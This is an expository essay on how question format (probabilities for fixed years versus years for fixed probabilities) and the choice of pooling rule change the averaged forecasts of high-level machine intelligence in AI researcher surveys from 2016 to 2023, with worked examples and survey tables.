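# Asking for probabilities by given years or years for given probabilities, and how the answers are averaged

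## Two ways to ask for a date and two ways to average the answers

A forecast of when something will happen is usually a set of probabilities spread over many years. A forecaster might think a technology could arrive in ten years, thirty or a hundred, so recording the forecast takes several questions. One method is to name some years and ask how likely the event is to happen by each of them. The other is to name some probabilities and ask by what year the event becomes that likely. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but AI researchers give very different answers depending on which method is used.

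The evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The survey asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach milestones such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 round, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same views.

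Each of those figures summarizes the answers of hundreds of people. One can average either the probabilities they give for each year or the years they give for each probability. This choice changes the resulting date too, even when the answers stay the same.

### One forecaster's curve

It helps to start with one person. Let T be the unknown time until the event. The forecaster's cumulative distribution function (CDF) is the curve F(t) that gives her probability that the event has happened by time t:

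F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. But it doesn't have to reach 100%. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens, their curve levels off at 80%.

The quantile Q(p) is the same curve in the other direction: the earliest time at which the probability reaches p. Q(50%) is the forecaster's 50% date, the number that headlines tend to quote. (The person whose curve levels off at 80% has a 50% date but no 90% date, a nuisance for anyone who later wants to average years.)

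Suppose a forecaster's curve is a straight line from 0% today to 100% in 50 years, so that F(t) = t/50 and Q(p) = 50p. Nobody's real beliefs are that straight, but it makes the arithmetic easy. In the fixed-years format, a surveyor asks for the probability of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the forecaster answers 20%, 40% and 80%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the surveyor asks how many years it takes for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and she answers 5, 25 and 45 years. The six answers are just different points on the same line.

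Answers in the two formats can be checked for consistency. If she had answered 40% for year 20 in one format and "50% after 15 years" in the other, she would have contradicted herself, because the chance that something has happened by a given year cannot fall from 50% in year 15 to 40% in year 20. The survey's two HLMI dates conflict in the same way, but between groups of respondents. A single curve cannot first reach 50% at both year 17 and year 34.

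### What the respondents read

The form for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes the full text of both HLMI questions, which were nearly identical in 2023. The fixed-probabilities version reads "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and repeats the line for 50% and 90%. The fixed-years version reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?" and repeats the question for 20 and 40 years. Both versions use the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Apart from the format, it is hard to find anything in the wording that could explain a doubling of the date.

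The 40 is unusual, since the survey's other fixed-years questions stop at 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the difference entered an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it for consistency. One of those other questions concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Different respondents got that question, again in one format or the other.

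The organizers kept each respondent in one format for the whole survey to limit confusion. Nobody saw both HLMI questions, so nobody could notice a conflict between their own answers and fix it. The conflict between the formats was already known by 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, noted of the two formats that respondents "do not treat them as logically equivalent", and reported the effect in all the survey's prediction questions and in pilot studies.

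Curve-fitting does not seem to explain the difference between the two formats. The organizers fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three answers. Two parameters cannot in general match three points, and the two formats supply points from different stretches of the curve, so a poor fit could in principle create a difference between people who agree. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, refitted the answers with curves that pass exactly through all three points and found little change in the pooled results. The format effect is also clear in the raw answers.

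### Three rules for pooling

A pooling rule turns many forecasters' curves into one. Adamczewski divides these rules into vertical ones, which combine the forecasters' probabilities for each year, and horizontal ones, which combine their years for each probability.

Probability averaging is the vertical rule that takes the mean. For n forecasters, the pooled curve is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

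Statisticians also call it the linear opinion pool, and it is the rule that ESPAI's organizers use for their published dates. Quantile averaging, or Vincentization, is its horizontal counterpart:

Q̄(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compares averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles as simple ways to combine expert opinions. Median pooling uses the middle value instead of the mean, and it works with either the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability.

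Averaging the same curves vertically or horizontally can give quite different results, as an example with two made-up forecasters shows. Ada is sure that the event will happen within 20 years, and her curve rises in a straight line from 0% today to 100% in year 20. Ben's curve is also a straight line, but it takes 80 years to reach 100%.

One way to pool the two forecasts is to average Ada's and Ben's probabilities for the same year. In year 16, Ada's line is at 80% and Ben's is at 20%. The mean is 50%, so the pooled 50% date is 16 years away. The other way is to average the years in which their lines reach the same probability. Ada's reaches 50% in year 10 and Ben's in year 40, so the pooled 50% date is the mean, 25 years away.

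| Years until the probability reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Ben | 8 | 40 | 72 |
| Probability averaging | 3.2 | 16 | 64 |
| Quantile averaging | 5 | 25 | 45 |

Quantile averaging produces another straight line, which reaches 100% in year 50. It is the curve of the single forecaster above, whose views lie between Ada's and Ben's. Probability averaging produces a bent line, which rises steeply to 62.5% in year 20, when Ada's forecast reaches 100%, and then slowly to 100% in year 80, because only Ben's forecast is still rising. It is the curve of someone who thinks that either Ada or Ben is right and that the two are equally likely to be. That person takes both very early and very late dates seriously, which is why probability averaging gives an earlier date than quantile averaging at 10% and 50% but a later one at 90%.

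Extreme views also affect the two averages differently. If Ben's line ran to 800 years instead of 80, the 50% date would move from 16 to about 19.5 years under probability averaging and from 25 to 205 years under quantile averaging.

Median pooling needs a third person, because the usual median of two numbers is their mean. Suppose Cleo's line reaches 100% in year 40. In any year before the lines reach 100%, her probability lies between Ada's and Ben's, and for any probability, her year lies between theirs. The pooled 50% date is therefore hers, 20 years away, whether we take the median of the probabilities or of the years. For the same three people, probability averaging gives about 17 years and quantile averaging about 23. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* contains a proof that the two medians agree more generally, under certain conditions. Adamczewski chose the median for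 the 2023 data because this agreement is convenient, but rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

### What people say and what is made of it

Ada's and Ben's answers stayed the same, and the estimate moved from 16 years to 25 only because the answers were averaged differently. In the survey, the gap between 17 and 34 years presumably arose because the question format changed what respondents wrote down, since Grace and colleagues describe treating all the HLMI answers the same way, fitting a gamma curve for each person and then averaging the probabilities.

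How to ask and how to average are separate choices, though they are easily confused because both are between years and probabilities. They can affect the date in opposite directions. In the survey, asking for probabilities gave the later date, but for Ada and Ben, averaging probabilities gives the earlier one. An analyst who has fitted a curve to every respondent can also apply any pooling rule to answers from either format. A survey that uses both formats can therefore yield several legitimate 50% dates for one event.

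Readers mostly see one figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report for policymakers that language models drafted and human researchers checked, gives the survey's "median" for HLMI as 2047 in the second sentence of its summary. The figure is accurate. It is the year in which the mean of the respondents' probabilities crosses 50%, with about half of the respondents answering in each format. But the word "median" could suggest that half of the researchers expect HLMI before 2047 and half after, or that the middle researcher named that year. Median pooling would be a different calculation. Sarma and colleagues warn in a footnote that framing can shift estimates by ten to 15 years; for HLMI in 2023 the two formats were 17 years apart.

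That is also more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a the change the RAND summary reports in the same sentence. Both surveys mixed the same two formats and pooled the answers by the same rule, so any bias from those choices should be roughly the same in each, and the direction of the change is easier to trust than the date itself. Readers can largely ignore the format when judging whether researchers' expectations have moved, but not when judging how long there is to prepare, because 17 years and 34 years call for different plans.

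Adamczewski would rather nobody quoted a 50% date alone, and suggests giving at least two points on the curve, such as the years at which the pooled probability reaches 20% and 80%. That would convey the uncertainty better, though both points would still depend on the format and the pooling rule. The practice of mixing the formats goes back to the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports that survey, found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate predictions, and so averaged over the two. Later rounds kept the practice, so the 2047 date lies between two incompatible sets of answers.

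## What the mathematics says about matching a format to an averaging rule

Averaging the answers as given amounts to probability averaging when the answers are probabilities and quantile averaging when they are years. The question format doesn't determine which rule to use, however, because the two rules rest on different assumptions about why forecasters disagree, and the wording of a question doesn't affect which assumption is true.

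### What the raw answers give directly

Suppose a surveyor asks a group of people how likely an event is within 20 years. The mean of their answers is F̄(20), the probability average at year 20. If the surveyor instead asks when the probability reaches 50%, the mean of the answers is Q̄(50%), the quantile average at 50%. Both results are exact, and neither requires fitting a curve or knowing what respondents think about other years or probabilities.

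Three made-up forecasters show what this amounts to. Dana, Eli and Fay each think that the chance of the event in the coming year, if it has not happened yet, always stays the same. Waiting times of this kind are exponential, and the median m fixes the whole curve:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Q(p) = m × log₂[1/(1 − p)]

Dana's median is 10 years, Eli's is 20 and Fay's is 90. If they answer both formats consistently, they write down these numbers:

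| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50% | 75% | 94% | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Eli | 29% | 50% | 75% | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| Fay | 7% | 14% | 27% | 13.7 | 90 | 299 |
| Mean | 29% | 46% | 65% | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |

The bottom row contains three points on the probability average and three on the quantile average, which are different curves. By year 40, the probability average reaches 65% and the quantile average reaches 50%. Everyone answered consistently, so there is no format effect here. An analyst who compared the raw means from the two formats would still find a contradiction, caused entirely by the averaging.

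Averaging answers is harder when the rule matches the other format. To average probabilities for year 20 from answers given in years, we need each person's probability for that year. Eli's is 50%, because he named year 20. Dana's answers show only that hers is between 50% and 90%, and Fay's that hers is between 10% and 50%, so the mean could be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

The problem is worse in the reverse case, when we want the mean 50% date but have only probabilities for given years. Dana's 50% date is year 10 and Eli's is year 20, but Fay's highest answer is 27%, for year 40. Her 50% date could be year 41 or year 4,000, so the mean has no upper limit. If her curve levels off below 50%, the mean is infinite.

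An analyst who wants to use the averaging rule that doesn't match the format therefore has to supply a full distribution for each person. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, describe the same asymmetry in epidemic forecasting, where teams often submit quantiles at fixed probabilities. Software can average those quantiles directly, but must interpolate each team's curve before averaging probabilities.

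The choice of curve matters more when there are fewer answers to fit it to. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, used forecasts of weekly Covid deaths, each given as 23 quantiles. They joined the quantiles with straight lines, and two ways of closing off the ends gave very similar results, since 23 points leave little to guess. AI researchers give only three answers each, so whatever a pooled curve shows beyond their last answer comes mostly from the family of curves the analyst picked.

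We know the full curves for Dana, Eli and Fay, so we can compute every version. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% after 22.8 years, when Dana's is 79%, Eli's is 55% and Fay's is 16%.

| Years until the probability reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 2.9 | 22.8 | 158 |
| Quantile averaging | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| Median pooling | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |

The three rules put the 50% date anywhere from 20 to 40 years away, for people whose beliefs are known exactly.

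### Equal means, unequal spread

Despite those differences, the first two rows of that table describe distributions with the same mean. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed that this holds whenever every forecaster's mean is finite. The mean of a waiting time is the area between its CDF and the 100% line. We can add up that area in vertical strips, one for each year, with height 1 − F(t), or in horizontal strips, one for each probability, with length Q(p). Probability averaging averages the heights of the vertical strips, and quantile averaging averages the lengths of the horizontal ones. Either way, the pooled area is the average of the individual areas, so both methods give the same mean.

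Dana's mean is 14.4 years, Eli's 28.9 and Fay's 129.8, and both pooled curves have a mean of 57.7, the average of the three. But headlines quote the 50% date, which is a median, and the two curves' medians are 17 years apart. Median pooling doesn't generally keep the average of the individual means. Its curve here is Eli's, with a mean of 28.9 years.

The spread differs too. Lichtendahl and colleagues also proved that the quantile average has the lower variance, and imagining how one would draw a random date from each pooled curve explains the result. For the probability average, pick a forecaster at random and then draw a date from her curve. The variance of that date is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between forecasters widens the curve. For the quantile average, pick a single random probability p, look up every forecaster's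 year for that p, and take the mean of the years. The variance of a mean can't exceed the average of the variances that go into it. Putting the two together gives

variance of quantile average ≤ average of individual variances ≤ variance of probability average

In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) proves both steps and works out when each becomes an equality. For Dana, Eli and Fay, averaging quantiles gives a standard deviation of 58 years, while averaging probabilities gives 93.

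Cooke also points out that the spread of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. I think this matters more than the inequality.

Ada's straight line ran from today to year 20, and Ben's from today to year 80. If Ada's line moves a century later, she is sure the event will happen between years 100 and 120. The quantile average is then a straight line from year 50 to year 100, as steep as before the move. It puts 40% of the probability between years 80 and 100, when neither forecaster thinks the event can happen, while the probability average puts none there.

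The same narrowing shows up in the densities. A forecaster's density f(t) is the slope of her CDF, roughly the probability she gives to a single year. The quantile curve is the CDF with its axes swapped, so its slope at p is 1/f(Q(p)). Averaging the quantile curves averages these slopes, and the pooled density h therefore satisfies

1/h(Q̄(p)) = [1/f₁(Q₁(p)) + … + 1/fₙ(Qₙ(p))] / n

h is the harmonic mean of the individual densities, each taken at that forecaster's own year for p. For the original Ada and Ben, the densities are 5% and 1.25% a year. Their harmonic mean is 2% a year, which is the slope of a line that takes 50 years to reach 100%. A harmonic mean is weighted heavily towards the smallest number. In Cooke's example, 0.01 and 0.99 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.0198. Since densities are low in the tails, the pooled curve rises slowly there and most of the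 probability ends up in the middle.

Quantile averaging also has the advantage of preserving a shape the forecasters share. If every quantile curve has the form aᵢ + bᵢq(p), with the same q but different locations aᵢ and scales bᵢ, the mean has that form too, with the average location and scale. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two normal distributions, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Their quantile average is a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5, while their probability average has two humps.

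Likewise, the quantile average of Dana's, Eli's and Fay's curves is an exponential with a median of 40 years, so the yearly chance of the event stays constant, as all three believe. Under the probability average, the yearly chance starts at about 3.6% and falls towards Fay's 0.8%. None of the three believes the chance falls, but as with Ada and Ben, the probability average represents the view of an onlooker who thinks one of the forecasters is right. For that onlooker, every year without the event is evidence against Dana's forecast.

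That onlooker's case is the best argument for probability averaging, and Howerton and colleagues base their advice on this kind of distinction. Probability averaging treats each forecast as a different way the world might be, so the pooled curve should keep the disagreement between forecasts. Under quantile averaging, the forecasts are noisy copies of one underlying distribution, and their disagreement should cancel out like measurement error. When no outcomes are available to test the rules, Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing the rule whose hypothesis is more plausible.

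Forecasts of HLMI are in that position, and both hypotheses seem partly true of them. Someone who expects it in 10 years and someone who expects it in 90 probably disagree about what it takes to build, and the average of 50 years would represent neither view. But some of the spread in any survey surely comes from haste and rounding, which nobody would want to preserve.

### Scoring works in both directions

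Answers in probabilities and answers in years are scored differently, so the choice of score might favor one averaging rule. For a probability, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event has happened by the given year and 0 if not. For a year Q given in answer to "when does the probability reach p?", the score is the quantile loss. If the event happens in year y, this loss is p × (y − Q) when y is later than Q and (1 − p) × (Q − y) when y is earlier.

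Added up over a whole curve, however, they give the same number. It is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call the most common score for forecasts of this kind:

CRPS = sum of the Brier scores over all years = 2 × sum of the quantile losses over all probabilities

The score can be calculated by integrating over years or over probabilities. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives both versions from one double integral, and the order of integration determines which version results. If a forecaster's probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over 50 years and the event happens in year 25, both versions give a score of 4.2 years, where lower is better.

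The averages have a similar symmetry. The mean of a list of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them. The probability average takes the mean at every year, so it minimizes the total squared vertical gap to the forecasters' curves, known as the squared Cramér distance. The quantile average takes the mean at every probability, so it minimizes the total squared horizontal gap, known as the squared Wasserstein distance, as *Statistical data analysis in the Wasserstein space* (2019) sets out.

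Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the vertical result for a broad family of scores that includes the CRPS, and offers it as a reason to prefer probability averaging because the pooled curve is the most central one. But quantile averaging is just as central if we measure the gaps in years, so the choice of how to measure the gaps determines which averaging rule the argument supports.

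Krüger has a second result that says more about how the rules behave. The probability average always scores better than the forecasters do on average, by an amount that depends only on how much they disagree and not on what happens. Taylor and Meng proved that the quantile average never scores worse than the forecasters' average either, but its advantage varies with the outcome. The original Ada and Ben make the contrast easy to see:

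| CRPS, in years, if the event happens | Today | In year 25 | In year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Ada's and Ben's scores | 16.7 | 10.6 | 46.7 |
| Probability averaging | 12.9 | 6.8 | 42.9 |
| Quantile averaging | 16.7 | 4.2 | 46.7 |

Probability averaging gains 3.75 years in every column. Quantile averaging gains 6.4 years if the event falls between the two forecasters' typical dates, where one is too early and the other too late. It gains nothing at the extremes, where both err in the same direction. The better rule therefore depends on when the event happens relative to the forecasts, which nobody knows in advance.

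### Why the median gives one curve

Median pooling gives the same result whether it is done vertically, on the probabilities for each year, or horizontally, on the years for each probability. The proof needs only the fact that, for each forecaster, Q(p) ≤ t exactly when F(t) ≥ p. For example, a forecaster's 50% date is year 20 or earlier exactly when her probability of the event by year 20 is at least 50%.

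Take an odd number of forecasters, say 2k + 1, so that a majority is k + 1.

1. The median of their years for p is at most t exactly when at least k + 1 of them have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
2. By the fact above, those are the same people who have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p.
3. At least k + 1 people have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when the median of the probabilities for year t is at least p.

The median year for p is therefore at most t exactly when the median probability at t is at least p. A curve and its own quantiles are related in the same way, so the two medians describe a single curve. This holds because a median depends only on how many forecasters are on each side of a line, and the count is the same whether we take it along the years or along the probabilities. In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, Taylor and Meng extended the result to medians taken along any slanted line between the two directions.

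With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually taken as the midpoint between the two middle values. That midpoint is an average, so the result again depends on whether dates or probabilities are averaged, though less than with a mean of all the answers. If a fourth forecaster, Gus, has an exponential curve and a median of 40 years, the middle two are Eli and Gus. The midpoint of their 50% dates is 30 years, but the midpoint of their probabilities reaches 50% after 27.8 years. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually close together, so the difference hardly matters.

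Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, give a geometric reason for the agreement. A median minimizes total absolute distance, and the absolute distance between two CDFs is the area between them, which is the same whether we add up vertical or horizontal gaps. Means minimize squared distance, and the vertical and horizontal totals can differ once the gaps are squared. A long, thin gap between two curves can have the same area as a short, tall one, but squaring the horizontal gaps gives more weight to the long one, and squaring the vertical gaps gives more weight to the tall one. This is also why one forecaster who gives very late years has such a large effect on a mean of years.

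The proof assumes that each person has one fixed curve, which can be read in two directions. If there is a format effect, people report different curves when asked in different ways, and the medians of the two sets of curves need not match.

The median does make the effect easier to detect. If two large random groups hold the same beliefs and report them consistently, the median years from one group and the median probabilities from the other should fall on one curve, apart from sampling error. An analyst can check this from the raw answers, without fitting anything. Raw means don't allow the same check, because the mean answers of Dana, Eli and Fay would fall on different curves even though each of them answers consistently in both formats.

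### The convenient rule can be the wrong one

Cooke notes that people often average quantiles to summarize answers without adding assumptions, although he knows of no guidance that recommends it. Averaging quantiles avoids an assumption about the parts of each person's curve that the questions didn't cover, but it makes an assumption about disagreement that can fail badly.

He tested it on 49 studies in which 530 experts had also judged 580 quantities from their own fields whose true values were known. For each study, he checked whether the true values fell above and below the pooled quantiles about as often as they should. The quantile average failed at the 5% significance level in 28 studies and at the 0.1% level in 15. The equally weighted probability average failed at the 5% level in two studies and at the 0.1% level in one. The quantile averages were typically too narrow.

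Their central estimates were also worse. The average of the experts' medians missed the true value by a factor of 1,472 on average, compared with 3.8 for the median of the probability average. A few enormous misses account for most of that difference, but probability averaging still did better by 0.43 to 0.63 on the geometric means, which are less sensitive to such misses.

This is compatible with a theorem of Krüger's, which assumes that forecasters are realistic, in the sense that they score on average as well as their own curves imply they should. Under that assumption, both pooled curves are underconfident as measured by the CRPS, and quantile averaging is better calibrated. But only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts passed the 5% test individually. When individuals are overconfident, the extra width of the probability average partly compensates.

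Quantile averaging did better in other data, when Lichtendahl and colleagues compared it with probability averaging on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists. It did better even where the probability average was already overconfident. Taylor and Meng list further studies on both sides and conclude that the choice is an empirical matter for each application.

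In both comparisons, the averaging rule that could be applied to the experts' answers without fitting curves did worse. That rule was quantile averaging for Cooke's experts, who stated quantiles, and probability averaging for the economists, who stated probabilities.

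## Surveys of AI researchers that assigned the format at random

Four surveys of AI researchers have assigned the question format at random: the three rounds of ESPAI and a 2019 survey by a partly overlapping team. In all four, people asked for probabilities put human-level AI later than people asked for years. The pattern is less regular for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and in the 2019 survey people asked for probabilities often put these tasks earlier.

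Here, the years group is the respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format and answered with years, and the probability group is those who got the fixed-years format and answered with probabilities. If the two groups' answers are consistent and the years group's median date for a 50% chance is year 40, the probability group's median chance for year 40 should be about 50%.

### The 2016 survey

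The organizers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked for years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI within 40 years.

Some respondents answered questions about jobs instead. They forecast when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally forecast FAOL. The table lists every case where a year named by the years group matches one on the probability group's list.

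| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Chance by then, years group | Chance by then, probability group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| One of the last occupations | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

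The probability group's figures are lower in eight of the nine rows. AI Impacts describes this group's forecasts as "universally" later, which is slightly too strong, since the two groups agree about truck drivers at year 10. The
gap also varies a lot, reaching 40 percentage points at year 50 for AI researchers and surgeons. The probability group thinks surgery is about as likely as not to be automated by then, while the other group thinks it is nearly certain.

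The supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* contains a regression of respondents' 50% dates for HLMI on their format, region, gender, seniority and citations. The years group's dates were about 29% closer, with a p-value of 0.044. This is weak evidence by itself, but it contradicts the statement in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) that no statistical analysis supported the 2016 difference. The result also depends on fitted curves, because at least half of the probability group gave HLMI a 30% chance or less within 40 years, so their 50% dates had to be extrapolated. Region mattered far more in the same regression. Researchers who had studied in North America gave dates nearly three times as far away as those who had studied in Asia.

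Before surveying any researchers, the organizers tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, and most of the questions showed the same effect. *Chance date bias*, a short AI Impacts page on the effect, reports that the workers' forecasts were consistently later in the fixed-years format but gives no figures. The tests suggest that the effect isn't peculiar to AI researchers, but without figures it is unclear whether expertise makes it smaller. The page calls the evidence for the bias "modest" and adds that AI Impacts had not seen the bias elsewhere.

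### The same people three years later

The 2019 survey went to researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences, and 289 of them gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. Its definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's HLMI because machines had to outperform the median person paid to do a task on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than on every task.

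Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found the format effect again. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, they report that the years group gave timelines 57% shorter than the probability group's, after allowing for demographic and professional differences. The figure seems to be a slip, because their regression coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the years group's timelines about 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. They also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against picking out whichever of many variables happens to look significant. This is less of a worry for the format than for the other variables, because there was already reason, from the 2016 survey, to expect an effect in this direction.

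Zhang and colleagues also went back to the people who had answered in 2016. Forty-nine of them gave a second forecast that could be matched to their first, with the original definition of HLMI and in the same format as before. Their median answers were:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years group (27 people): years to 10%, 50% and 90% | 17, 47, 97 | 20, 40, 100 |
| Probability group (22 people): chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 2%, 10%, 22% | 1%, 4%, 10% |

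In 2019, the years group gave year 40 as the point with a 50% chance, while the probability group gave a 10% chance by year 40. That 40-percentage-point gap is twice the gap in the full 2016 sample.

Since 2016, the years group's answers had barely changed (p = 0.86), while the probability group had become more doubtful (p = 0.03). So in this panel even the trend, which is usually safer to trust than the date, depends on the format. The groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but it is still a reason to check a trend in both formats before trusting it.

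The groups are also so small that the means are nearly useless. In 2016, the 27 people's answers for a 90% chance had a mean of 11,315 years and a median of 97 years.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

The 2022 round of ESPAI had 738 respondents, again from NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format produced systematically later predictions that year too, but they don't give separate dates for the two formats, so their report doesn't show how large the difference was.

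The 2023 survey expanded to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. The HLMI comparison includes 875 people in the years group and 837 in the probability group. Their pooled 50% dates, 17 and 34 years away respectively, come from fitted curves, but the raw medians show a similar gap. The years group's median for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the probability group's medians were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. With more than 800 people in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the doubling.

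In 2016, one format group gave a median 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, and the other gave 30%. In 2023, the groups gave the same medians for HLMI within 20 years. Respondents now expected HLMI much sooner, but the gap between the formats was still 20 percentage points.

This time the trend doesn't depend on the format. Grace and colleagues tested the change since 2022 in the years group alone and found a clear move to earlier dates (p = 0.0001). They also point out that even the probability group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022.

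### Narrow tasks are less consistent

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks. Each respondent forecast when four of them, chosen at random, would become feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. The probability group had to give the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The format made a large difference for the task of writing a good high-school history essay. The years group's median for a 50% chance was 7 years, so the probability group should have put the chance within 10 years above 50%, but its median answer was 25%. The gap was even wider for the task of beating the best Go players after training on no more games than a human plays. The years group put a 90% chance at 19.5 years, while the probability group put the chance within 20 years at 25%.

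For other tasks, the effect disappears around the 50% mark. For example, both groups gave a 50% chance that a machine would read text aloud as well as a voice actor within 10 years. For some tasks, the effect reverses. The group asked for years gave 10 years for a 50% chance of machines transcribing noisy speech, assembling any Lego set and faking a new song by a particular artist. The group asked for probabilities gave these tasks chances of 65%, 57.5% and 60% within 10 years.

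The median forecasts of the group asked for probabilities were later than those of the group asked for years on 23 of the 32 tasks, level at the 50% mark on six and earlier on three. These aren't 32 independent tests, because each person contributed to four tasks.

Each exception probably means little on its own. In the 2016 figures that Zhang and colleagues reprint, only 13 people gave years for the Lego task and 22 gave probabilities. The middle half of those 22 answers ran from 30% to 89%. With so few answers, spread so widely, the median could easily be 7.5 points too high.

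The 2019 survey is harder to dismiss as noise, because the reversals are larger and more common. It repeated many of the 2016 tasks, but asked the probability group about 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. In nine tasks, the years group's median date for a 50% chance was exactly year 5 or year 10, which allows a direct comparison. The probability group was *more* optimistic in six of the nine. Some of the same tasks had shown no difference in 2016, or the usual one:

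| Task | Years to 50%, 2016 | Years to 50%, 2019 | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Chance within 10 years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay | 7 | 10 | 25% | 85% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| Recognize an object seen once | 8 | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70% |

The essay row shows the most striking contrast. Between the two surveys, the years group's date moved three years further away, while the probability group's chance for year 10 more than tripled.

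Progress in AI can't easily explain this, since it should have made both groups more optimistic. The changes in wording can't easily explain it either, since they should have lowered the probabilities. The 2019 survey asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", which is harder than being feasible, and it replaced the high-school essay with a 10-page college essay.

The list of years is a more plausible explanation. Ten years was the nearest date on the list in 2016 and the furthest in 2019. If people judge a date partly by its place on the list, ten years would seem soon in the first survey and distant in the second. The 2019 medians for these tasks come from groups of only 11 to 23 people, so the evidence for this is weak. But part of the apparent effect of asking for probabilities may come from the surveyors' choice of years.

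### Later throughout, or flatter?

A probability group could look more cautious in two ways. Its whole curve could lie further to the right, so that it reaches every probability later. Or its curve could be flatter, starting higher and rising more slowly, so that it crosses the years group's curve and gives earlier dates for low probabilities and later dates for high ones. The *Chance date bias* page describes the 2016 fixed-years answers about HLMI and occupations as "a little flatter".

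The answers about retail salespeople illustrate the flatter pattern. In 2016, the years group gave a 10% chance at 5 years, 50% at 13.5 and 90% at 20. The probability group gave 30% within 10 years, which fits between the first two points, but only 60% by year 20 and 91.5% by year 50. The groups roughly agree on when automation becomes a real possibility but not on when it becomes nearly certain.

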